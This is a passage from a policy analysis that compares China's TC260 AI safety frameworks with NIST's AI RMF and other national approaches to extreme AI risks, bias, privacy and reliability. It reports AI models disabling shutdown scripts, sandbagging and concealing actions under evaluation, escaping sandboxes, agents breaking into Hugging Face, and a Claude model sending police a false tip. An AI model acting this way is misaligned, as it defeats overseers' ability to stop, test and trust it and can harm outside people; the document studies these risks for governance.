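TC260 was more specific about weapons, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed less than a year earlier, uses almost the same four verbs, also mentions non-experts, and then has a similar passage on automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. TC260 cites no source, but the resemblance is too close to be an accident. The Chinese version drops radiological weapons and adds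 missiles.

TC260's remedies for weapons misuse are also firmer. It says developers should exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training data and improve their ability to trace how customers use their systems, while NIST's profile suggests removing some CBRN information where appropriate. TC260's rule is hard to apply because it doesn't explain what counts as sensitive, and much of the biology that would help an attacker is also in ordinary textbooks.

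TC260 also proposed that the government register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, and require safety protection throughout their life cycle. The proposal resembles the reporting duty in Biden's order, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but TC260 does not specify a number.

### Version 2.0: circuit breakers and five levels of risk

Version 2.0, released on September 15, 2025, made the loss-of-control scenario more dramatic. According to The Straits Times, TC260 wrote that AI might undergo a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. TC260 also added a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control," which an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. Adding the leap may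 not be an improvement, because a safety team that expects loss of control only after a leap has little reason to look for it in current models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during routine testing.

TC260 improved the remedies more than the scenario. For "extreme situations," it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control." Presumably, a circuit breaker would stop the system automatically when it passed a set limit, and one-click control would let a person stop it at once. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 listed human control as the first principle and called for control systems at critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority."

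The phrase "extreme situations" is too vague to serve as the set limit that a circuit breaker needs. A button helps only if people know they should press it, and for days in July 2026 OpenAI's staff did not. Neither device works on a copy of a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machine, which is a serious limitation in China because its leading developers publish their models' weights. Sheehan and Singer found that version's answer to open-source risks unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

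TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning the spread of dangerous knowledge rather than the escape of an AI system. It was particularly concerned that extremists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer quote one countermeasure, excluding sensitive data from training, that comes almost word for word from version 1.0. This doesn't address the new concern about retrieval, because retrieved documents come from outside the training data. A developer would have to check the model's answers or restrict what it can search.

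Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and "extremely serious." The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

TC260's grading improves on NIST's advice on initial priorities by including intelligence. The coding agent that interacts only with computers could get a low priority under NIST's advice, but its abilities would count toward a higher grade under TC260's system. Like the AI RMF, the other two factors work poorly for research models. Before release, a model has no setting and no users, so only its intelligence could raise its grade.

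### Version 3.0: incidents that have already happened

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) was published on September 14, 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn on their own and recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch closely whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control. This language is stronger than that of 2024 because it describes a present trend. However, the framework attaches no instruction to this warning and sets no threshold for excessive self-improvement.

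The drafters also call for active study of consensus rules on catastrophic risk, in the same sentence that makes AI innovation and development the first priority. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, already quotes TC260's call for "consensus-based guidelines" on the subject. The paper defines a catastrophe as an event that does at least billions of dollars of damage, which it considers consistent with the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief. TC260 could therefore base a definition of "catastrophic" on a document the Chinese government already uses, much as NIST could have done with its own SP 800-30.

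The most useful change is an entry on model behavior that departs from expectations. TC260 writes that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and bypass security measures. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The closest entry in version 1.0 concerned the future and came last among the ethical risks, while the new one appears with hallucination in a short list of flaws inherent in models.

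The new entry also gives a more plausible cause. Version 1.0 describes an uncontrollable AI that seeks power, whereas version 3.0 describes a model trying to finish its task. The second account better fits the incidents of 2026, since most of what OpenAI's agents did was aimed at completing their assigned tests. Engineers can also test it by giving a model a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule. TC260 has kept the older fear separately, in the introduction to its list of risks. There it places a possible escape from human control among the "derivative" risks, which concern AI's effects on society.

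A box beside the entry cites industry reports of three kinds of incident, without naming any company. Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script after a user told them to stop. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behavior makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust. The second kind of incident matters most for a framework that relies on testing, because a developer could carry out every recommended test and get results that understate the risk.

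NIST left loss of control out of the Generative AI Profile because of its evidence rule. TC260 included the risk in its framework in 2024, when it had almost no incidents to cite, and rewrote the entry once it had some. The early version was vague and partly wrong about the cause, but the framework already covered the subject when evidence became available.

AI agents have their own section and an appendix, nine pages long in the Chinese text, that sets out a risk management framework. The section lists four groups of risk: misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Most of these concern an outsider hijacking an agent. Of the four, only the entry on planning comes close to describing an agent that exceeds its instructions by itself. Under cybersecurity, TC260 also warns that agents pursuing legitimate goals might start attacks on their own.

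TC260's earlier 90-page report on agents had a similar balance. It identified 11 threats and dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing organization Concordia AI. The report also included "system intervention mechanisms," which suggests some concern about human control.

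### Grading the three versions

| Risk and version | Named | Defined | Assessed | Limited | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse, 1.0 and 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Loss of control, 1.0 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Loss of control, 2.0 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Loss of control, 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

The table gives CBRN misuse partial credit for assessment because, under the framework, developers should trace how customers use their systems. It also gives partial credit for a limit because the rule on training data is a flat exclusion. China Daily mentions no change to the weapons wording in version 3.0, so the table does not grade that version's wording separately. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 mention autonomous replication only as one step in the larger scenario, and they neither define it nor set a test for it.

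Loss of control gets partial grades for assessment and limits because version 2.0 introduced risk levels and TC260 wants countermeasures to match them. The "Yes" for a definition in version 3.0 is generous. Two engineers could agree that a model had disabled its shutdown script, but a model that hides its abilities may still be under human control.

On paper, China's framework covers chemical and biological misuse more fully than the AI RMF does, and loss of control much more fully. But NIST's draft AI 800-1 gives more detail on how to assess a model for chemical and biological misuse than version 1.0 of TC260's framework does.

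### Tests, limits and duties behind the words

A partial grade for assessment could mean that a method is nearly ready or that nobody has begun one, and Chinese testing provides some evidence for each. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, released a new edition of its AI safety benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that the new edition added a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. China therefore has a state-backed test for some of the risks TC260 describes. But CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, not to the CAC, and its use of the test does not make the test part of TC260's framework.

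Five months later, the authorities were building another benchmark. Chen (2026) describes it in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* as a state-led effort to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. An official at the CAC's data and technology center said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. If testers do not yet run these fairly ordinary tests routinely, they are unlikely to have a dependable routine test for models that deceive their evaluators.

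One CAICT report shows where loss of control stood among the government's concerns before the incidents of summer 2026. The report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, data leaks from chatbots got medium priority despite fairly low severity, while loss of control got "medium-low" priority despite very high severity, because CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. CAICT recommended watching the risk over the long term. Still, such a ranking puts the worst outcomes below routine ones until the technology matures, which may leave little time to prepare. Under the AI RMF's rule on safety, a risk of death or serious injury would have come first.

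TC260 has a five-level grading scale, but Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that the drafters expect regulators in each sector to adapt it. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal grading standard, which could eventually supply the missing threshold for triggering a circuit breaker. However, a regulator of hospitals or banks would naturally grade the systems those institutions use, and a frontier developer's unreleased models don't belong to any such sector.

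The CAC came closest to imposing duties in May 2026, when it issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and that they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These aims are sensible, but a duty to improve is hard to break, because a developer with very poor monitoring could comply by making it slightly better. Version 3.0 may set firmer limits for open-source models, since 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a state television interview, reports that it lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using them.

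Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main driver of China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs in a supporting role. This weakens the best argument for taking what the framework says about extreme risks seriously, which is that TC260's guidance quickly becomes binding. The standards that came into force within a year of version 1.0 concerned labels on AI-generated content, a subject on which the authorities already wanted rules. They show that the standards process moves quickly when the Communist Party cares about the result, but it is not yet clear how much the Party cares about models that deceive their evaluators.

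China's leaders have reason to care about these risks because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's. Chinese models can pose this danger too. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. In November, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, Chinese officials were preparing legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems but had given no timetable.

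### Diplomacy or a domestic roadmap

TC260's strong language on extreme risks is an early sign of domestic rules if TC260 writes for Chinese ministries and developers. But if it writes mainly for foreign governments, the language may be meant to win influence abroad and could remain without tests or duties to back it.

The first page of Version 1.0 supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 states there that the framework is meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. Each version has come with an English translation, and Chinese leaders have also taken up the theme before foreign audiences. In February 2025, China launched what it described as its counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the country was starting to discuss catastrophic risks and international coordination more concretely.

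The link is closest in version 3.0. At an international AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control," including laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the danger of losing control of AI, compiled this memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. Two months after the speech, TC260 repeated Xi's list in the same order in version 3.0, under the principle of "preventing loss of control." That principle was already in version 2.0, ten months before the speech, so only the list of measures could have come from Xi. Version 3.0 also appeared shortly before AI talks between China and the United States.

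The repetition can also support the other reading. Chinese ministries look to the top leader's phrases to learn what they may safely work on, so TC260 could have copied Xi's words to give its standards program political cover. Sheehan and Singer argue that version 2.0 is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The CAC released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. They also note that the framework has led to domestic standards. Version 3.0 came out at the opening of the same event, and its nine pages on managing the risks of agents would be of little use to diplomats.

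The framework as a whole seems aimed more at a domestic audience than a foreign one, because few drafters would write dozens of detailed measures for Chinese developers only to impress foreign audiences. The case is weaker for the passages on catastrophic risk, which are short and general, repeat the leadership's public statements, and mainly call for studying international consensus rules. The entry on deceptive models is an exception among them because it is specific, technical and unflattering to an industry the government wants to promote.

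Even a purely domestic roadmap may lead only to modest rules. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice. TC260's working group on AI safety is due to update its plan of standards. AI Safety in China treats the timing as a key indicator, but the contents will matter more. A standard requiring developers to prove they can shut down an agent that resists would be strong evidence for the domestic reading. If the new standards only add more labeling rules, the language on loss of control will have little more practical effect than it had in 2024.

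## Extreme risks beside bias, privacy and reliability

TC260 lists discrimination, data leaks and loss of human control in one document, but a single document can't show how much attention a government gives to each. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University tried to measure this for the United States by coding hundreds of policy documents for the risks they mention. Their counts suggest that federal documents give little attention to loss of control but a fair amount to weapons misuse.

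### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) drew on 684 US federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, standards and guidance at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The last major activity on each document fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document for its coverage of 24 types of risk. A document got the lowest score for a risk it never mentioned, the middle score for a brief mention, and the top score, "good coverage," for detailed governance measures, typically a paragraph or more.

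| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 (27%) |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 (26%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 (43%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 (43%) |
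| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 (11%) |

Reliability and privacy rank high, as most people would expect, but bias does not. More documents mention cyberattacks and weapons than mention discrimination. (The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories, so the weapons count may really be 160. It exceeds the count for discrimination either way.)

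The category closest to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Only 38 documents mention it, about a fifth as many as mention privacy. Those 38 are about as likely to go into detail as the documents on privacy or reliability, so the main difference is that fewer officials and legislators raise the subject. Nine documents mention multi-agent risks, which include collusion between AI systems. Six months after the study's cutoff, OpenAI's agents were cooperating before they broke into Hugging Face.

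None of the 24 categories is limited to CBRN misuse or to autonomous replication. The weapons category also includes malware and autonomous weapons, so a bill about hacking counts toward it. The number of documents on biological weapons must therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Autonomous replication falls partly under dangerous capabilities and partly under AI pursuing its own goals.

### How far to trust the counts

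AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that don't mention AI. It therefore omits older laws on weapons and civil rights statutes that prohibit biased hiring tools, though such statutes may protect applicants better than any AI guidance. No comparable body of older law covers software that escapes its operators' control, so counting general laws would probably make loss of control look even more neglected.

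The totals also give every document equal weight, so proposed bills count as much as enacted laws. A section of a flood-forecasting act that creates a hydrology fellowship and lists machine learning as a possible research topic counts as much as a major executive order.

The coding has had limited checking. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the project chose Claude after a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are too few to test the rare categories. If those six were typical of the federal collection, there was about a 70 percent chance that none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, also found that the model tended to count a risk as covered when a document merely used the language of governance, so some of the counts are probably too high.

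A much smaller analysis, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, points the other way. It scored 21 prominent governance documents on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. Alignment and control got the highest average of eight groups of risks, at 1.04, and economic risks got the lowest, at 0.30. The choice of documents explains some of this, because the author picked them partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included company safety policies. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each scored 2.3 on alignment and control. Without those two, the average would drop to about 0.91, which is still the highest. None of the eight groups is specifically for bias or privacy, so the essay can't show whether those risks get more attention than loss of control.

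Both analyses found that documents name risks much more often than they do anything about them. In Hung's sample, no risk got good coverage in even half of the documents that mentioned it. In the smaller sample, 88 percent of the scores were 0 or 1, and a score of 1 means the document mentions the risk but has no working provision for it.

### Which risks the seven characteristics serve

A framework can also help with a risk it was not written to address. In Measures 2.5 to 2.11 of the AI RMF, NIST asks organizations to evaluate seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table sorts these characteristics by the risks they help with.

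| Characteristic | Everyday use | Use against extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Fewer false answers | Mixed: a reliable model may also help an attacker more |
| Safe | Fewer injuries from faulty systems | Tests of safe failure and shutdown |
| Secure and resilient | Fewer data breaches | Protection against model theft and attempts to defeat safeguards |
| Accountable and transparent | Applicants learn that AI assessed them | Outsiders learn of test results and incidents |
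| Explainable and interpretable | A borrower learns why a bank refused a loan | Researchers look for hidden objectives |
| Privacy-enhanced | Fewer leaks of personal data | Little, and it can limit monitoring for misuse |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Less discrimination | Little |

Four of the seven characteristics help with both everyday and extreme risks, and only privacy and fairness do little against extreme ones. The list is therefore less tilted toward everyday harms than its reputation suggests. However, it lacks a separate characteristic for human control, which TC260 put first among its principles of trustworthy AI in 2025. NIST covers shutdown under safety, so an organization that takes "safe" to mean "unlikely to injure anyone" could evaluate all seven characteristics without testing whether people could stop its system.

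NIST recognizes that the characteristics can conflict. For example, a developer who wants to catch people planning a biological attack has to scan users' conversations, which reduces everyone's privacy. NIST wants measurements to inform such decisions and lists options that range from recalibrating a system to removing it from use. It does not say how much privacy a given reduction in extreme risk is worth, and a developer can't easily work this out without reliable numbers for both.

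### India and Singapore

India released its AI Governance Guidelines on November 5, 2025. An official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists "loss of control over AI systems" among the risks, along with misinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, market concentration and threats to national security. The list does not mention CBRN weapons. The drafting committee recommended mandatory human oversight and safeguards against loss of control in "sensitive and critical sectors," but the summary does not define loss of control or set a threshold for action. Like TC260's emergency controls, a duty confined to critical sectors would not cover a developer's unreleased model.

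Two other parts of the Indian guidelines could hinder action on extreme risks. One of the seven guiding principles, "Innovation over Restraint," applies when other things are equal. Other things are rarely equal when a risk is extreme, so a careful official could set the principle aside, but a developer could cite it against a precaution whose benefit nobody can measure. The committee also wants a national risk assessment framework based on evidence of "real-world harms." Like NIST's evidence rule for the Generative AI Profile, this could exclude a danger until it has hurt someone.

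Official accounts of the guidelines also differ in emphasis. In an earlier release, the Press Information Bureau (2025) listed bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of risk. Someone who coded only that list would conclude that India was concerned entirely with everyday harms.

Singapore's approach is more practical. Its regulator for information technology and media, IMDA, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organizations that deploy AI agents. IMDA describes the risks of agents as "familiar" because agents are software built on language models. It asks organizations to judge an agent's risk by what the agent can do, whether its actions are reversible, and how much it decides for itself. IMDA rates an agent confined to a sandbox as less risky than one that can change data in outside systems.

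Anyone applying these criteria would have flagged the coding agent in the earlier example, which a careless reader of NIST's advice ranked low. IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, and regular checks that this approval is still effective, such as tracking how often people overrule the agent. It advises organizations to preserve their employees' skills, partly so that work can continue if an agent fails.

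On the five levels, IMDA's guidance partly provides a method for assessing whether an organization can control its agents, and its approval checkpoints are a partial limit. But the guidance creates no legal duty, and IMDA wrote it for deployment, while the worst incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests.

### Why everyday harms came first

Officials could meet the victims of everyday harms, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to testify about it. A person who loses a job opportunity to a biased hiring tool, for example, can describe the injury, find others with the same complaint and sue.

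Discrimination and privacy risks also fit existing law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that a risk's coverage may depend on how directly it maps onto established regulatory concepts and whether legal or technical frameworks for it already exist. Discrimination and privacy already had such concepts and frameworks, including ready-made measurements. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring tests under which a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests possible discrimination. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so an auditor knows to investigate. When NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, auditors had no comparable figure for loss of control.

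NIST also wanted its framework to be widely used, so it had good reason to begin with problems common to most organizations that use AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, while many organizations use AI to screen applicants, answer customers or detect fraud.

This explanation also accounts for the relatively good coverage of weapons, which, unlike loss of control, already had their own laws and government departments. Of the 684 federal documents, 415 mention national security. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* similarly concludes, from a different sample, that governance follows "institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude." Officials had sensible reasons for starting with everyday harms, but these had little to do with the size of the risks, so they don't justify keeping the same priorities indefinitely.

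### The distraction argument

Some critics do not want governments to shift more attention to extreme risks. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the argument that talent, money and attention are finite, so focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts them from existing harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalized communities.

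*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that governments are diverting resources to governance mechanisms that are "impossible to design without the threatened entity," meaning a superintelligent system. That may be true of some proposals, but not of the measures that would have helped in 2026. A developer can monitor its tests, restrict a model's network access and give someone the authority to stop a run, all without knowing what a superintelligence would be like.

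The argument's weak point is its assumption that, because attention is finite, attention to extreme risks must reduce attention to present harms. It could instead come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more interested in AI's harms generally. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the causes that critics propose. They say, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

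### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument with three preregistered online experiments involving 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some groups read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

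The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
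| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only clearly significant one. The fall in perceived impact in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction, but the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

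This is good evidence that alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, whereas a legislator with one free week or a foundation with one grant has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also did not study legislators, regulators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that their result counts against distraction among individuals but notes that it leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

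### Evidence about institutions

The evidence on institutions is patchier, but little of it supports the distraction argument. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that societal risks accounted for 50.9 percent of North American news coverage of AI risks, and existential risks for 6.7 percent. (The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.) Existential risks could still have displaced some other coverage, but at that share they can't have displaced much. Funders also continued to support work on AI's current harms. In November 2023, after months of public argument about extinction, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for it.

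In US federal policy, attention to extreme risks and attention to harms such as bias have mostly increased and decreased together. Biden's Executive Order 14110 dealt with both, and the Trump administration cut language about both in 2025, so it is very unlikely to have cut fairness to make room for extreme risks. Critics who say extreme risks distract from other harms could better cite the September 2026 accord, since its controls concern models' capabilities and alignment, but efforts against discrimination had lost much of their federal support more than a year earlier.

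### Shared measures and scarce resources

The two sets of risks also overlap more than the debate implies. Hung and colleagues compared their counts with a survey of 272 experts. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, those experts gave 18 of the 24 types of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. Only a handful of the 24 concern weapons or loss of control, so the experts must have thought that several everyday risks could become catastrophic.

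Many measures address both extreme risks and problems of bias, privacy and reliability, such as the outside evaluations and whistleblower protections in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Incident reporting could also do so. India plans a national database of AI incidents, which could record both a discriminatory lending system and an agent that escaped its test environment. To include the escape, though, the database would have to accept reports of events that harmed nobody.

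*Mind the Gap!* pairs the transparency that AI ethics researchers want with the interpretability that safety researchers want, and accountability with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI work that people can't check directly). These pairings are promising but somewhat optimistic. A borrower who is refused a loan needs a reason she can understand and challenge. A researcher looking for a hidden objective in a model needs to examine its internals, and the findings might mean nothing to the borrower. The two projects could share some tools but would still need separate budgets.

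Work on extreme risks probably competes little for staff with work on bias, privacy and reliability, because the two need different specialists. A trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs biologists, and an audit of a hiring tool needs statisticians and employment lawyers. Money and senior officials' time are easier to shift between the two, so an agency with a fixed budget may have to choose between the trial and the audit.

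The choice is harder for a small organization. A hospital with two people responsible for AI risk should probably have them spend their time checking whether its diagnostic software works equally well for all patients. If a general framework also required them to test the underlying model for help with biological weapons, they would do it badly and repeat work that the model's developer could do once for all its customers.

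## What safety researchers asked for and the extensions they drafted

Safety researchers began asking NIST to cover extreme risks in 2021, before the agency had published a draft of the AI RMF. Some expected NIST to lack the resources to write detailed guidance on these risks, so they wrote it themselves. Their texts are much more specific than NIST's about when a developer should stop, although many of their numbers are based on little evidence.

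### Requests to NIST

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research group, answered NIST's 2021 request for information by proposing to define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. The consequences would include harm to society as well as to the organization. Under this formula, the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier risk register would count as a $10 billion exposure instead of $50 million, and would rank far above the data breach.

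Baum acknowledged that many developers "will not be well equipped" to estimate the probability or consequences of rare events. They might do better at judging specific factors that make a disaster more likely or more harmful, and Baum suggested that NIST research how those factors affect risk. Baum also wanted organizations to update their assessments regularly, for example once a year, because an assessment of today's risks would miss those of future systems.

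Researchers at UC Berkeley told NIST the same year that assessing a system's intended uses was necessary but not sufficient. This matters most for general-purpose models, which people can use in ways the developer never planned.

In June 2022 the Foundation for American Innovation published a summary of an anonymous comment to NIST, which asked for low-probability, high-consequence risks to be "a central element" of the framework. It cited COVID-19 as proof that failing to prepare for unlikely disasters is dangerous. Its main examples were autonomous weapons that attack civilians and AI systems that fail while helping to run power grids or hospitals, and it did not mention biological weapons.

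In a related request from industry, the US Chamber of Commerce, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, asked NIST to "specifically address situations where risk cannot be measured" without limiting innovation.

| Request | Requester | What NIST did in AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider catastrophic risks explicitly | Baum | Named them once, in the instruction to cease |
| Multiply probability by consequences, including those for society | Baum | Defined risk as a composite of the two and listed harms to society, but prescribed no formula |
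| Make unlikely but severe risks central | Foundation for American Innovation | Noted that such risks exist, and put risks of death or serious injury first |
| Look past intended uses | Berkeley researchers | Partly did so, by including misuse under resilience |
| Use a rating scale that covers catastrophic effects on society | Barrett and colleagues | Left it out |
| Write a profile for general-purpose AI | Barrett and colleagues | Left it out, but published a profile for generative AI 18 months later |
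| Address risks that nobody can measure | US Chamber of Commerce | Told organizations to document them and consider ways of tracking them |

When the final text matches a request, the request may not have caused the match. Baum, for instance, thanked NIST for already mentioning risks to society. NIST also received comments from many other organizations and rarely explained its changes.

### Risk factors in place of probabilities

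In 2022 Barrett and colleagues drafted passages that NIST could have inserted directly into the AI RMF. Their method is close to Baum's suggestion because assessors look for risk factors and do not have to start by estimating a probability.

The developer first lists beneficial and harmful uses beyond the intended one. Product and policy staff take part, along with security specialists, who help think about misuse. The team repeats this at each major stage of the system's life, or at least once a year, and enters each misuse in the company's risk register.

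The team then rates the possible impact on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, taken from NIST's older guide SP 800-30. That scale reserves "high" for severe or catastrophic effects, such as deaths or major financial loss. Barrett and colleagues added factors that could lead to such effects for society as a whole:

- The same failure could occur in many critical systems at once.
- Small harms or biases could add up across a population.
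- People could find many high-impact uses or misuses that the developer did not intend.
- The system could help improve its own code or design.
- The developer could have specified the system's goals badly.

The earlier coding agent example shows how this helps. The agent installs software for many customers, including a water utility, so one bad fix could fail in many places at once. A reviewer could rate the agent's potential impact as high without estimating how likely the failure is.

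The factors are less useful for comparing frontier models with one another. Nearly every frontier model has many possible misuses and can write code, so almost all would get the same rating. The scale mainly helps a company identify which systems need a closer look.

Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors not to ignore a severe scenario just because they can't yet measure it. They suggest choosing in advance which events would trigger a new assessment, such as a safeguard not working as expected or a capability arriving years early.

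### When a developer would slow down or stop

Barrett and colleagues left their most demanding ideas for a later NIST profile on general-purpose AI. One was to increase the computing power used in training no more than threefold at a time and test the model after each increase. Large models can acquire abilities that nobody planned, and smaller steps give testers a better chance of noticing them while they are still weak.

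A developer that wanted to use 100 times as much computing power would need five steps, since 3⁴ is 81 and 3⁵ is 243. This would cost less than it may seem. Suppose the developer trains a separate model at each step, and each model uses a third as much computing power as the next:

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

All the smaller models together would then use at most half as much computing power as the final one. The time spent on testing could be a bigger burden than the extra computing for a company racing its rivals. The rule would also miss better algorithms, which can make a model more capable without extra computing power.

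Under the researchers' proposed stopping rule, a developer would not build or deploy an advanced AI agent that could cause physical harm and had a substantial chance of pursuing badly specified objectives, unless the developer could adequately prevent or detect the problem. This is clearer than NIST's instruction to cease when "catastrophic risks are present," because it describes a type of system. But the rule doesn't put a number on "substantial," so two developers could still disagree about the same agent.

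Other proposals were for developers to consider practical precautions, including installing off-switches in data centers before training and blocking models from using web forms during training. Blocking web forms would have been useful in tests too. If Anthropic had done so in its internal tests in July 2026, a Claude model probably could not have sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

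### The Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI

The Berkeley researchers did not wait for NIST to write the profile they had proposed. They released a first edition in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. In the newer edition, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, go through the AI RMF's subcategories and add advice for developers of large models. They treat nine steps as the minimum:

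1. Review the other eight steps before each major decision to develop or deploy a model (Manage 1.1).
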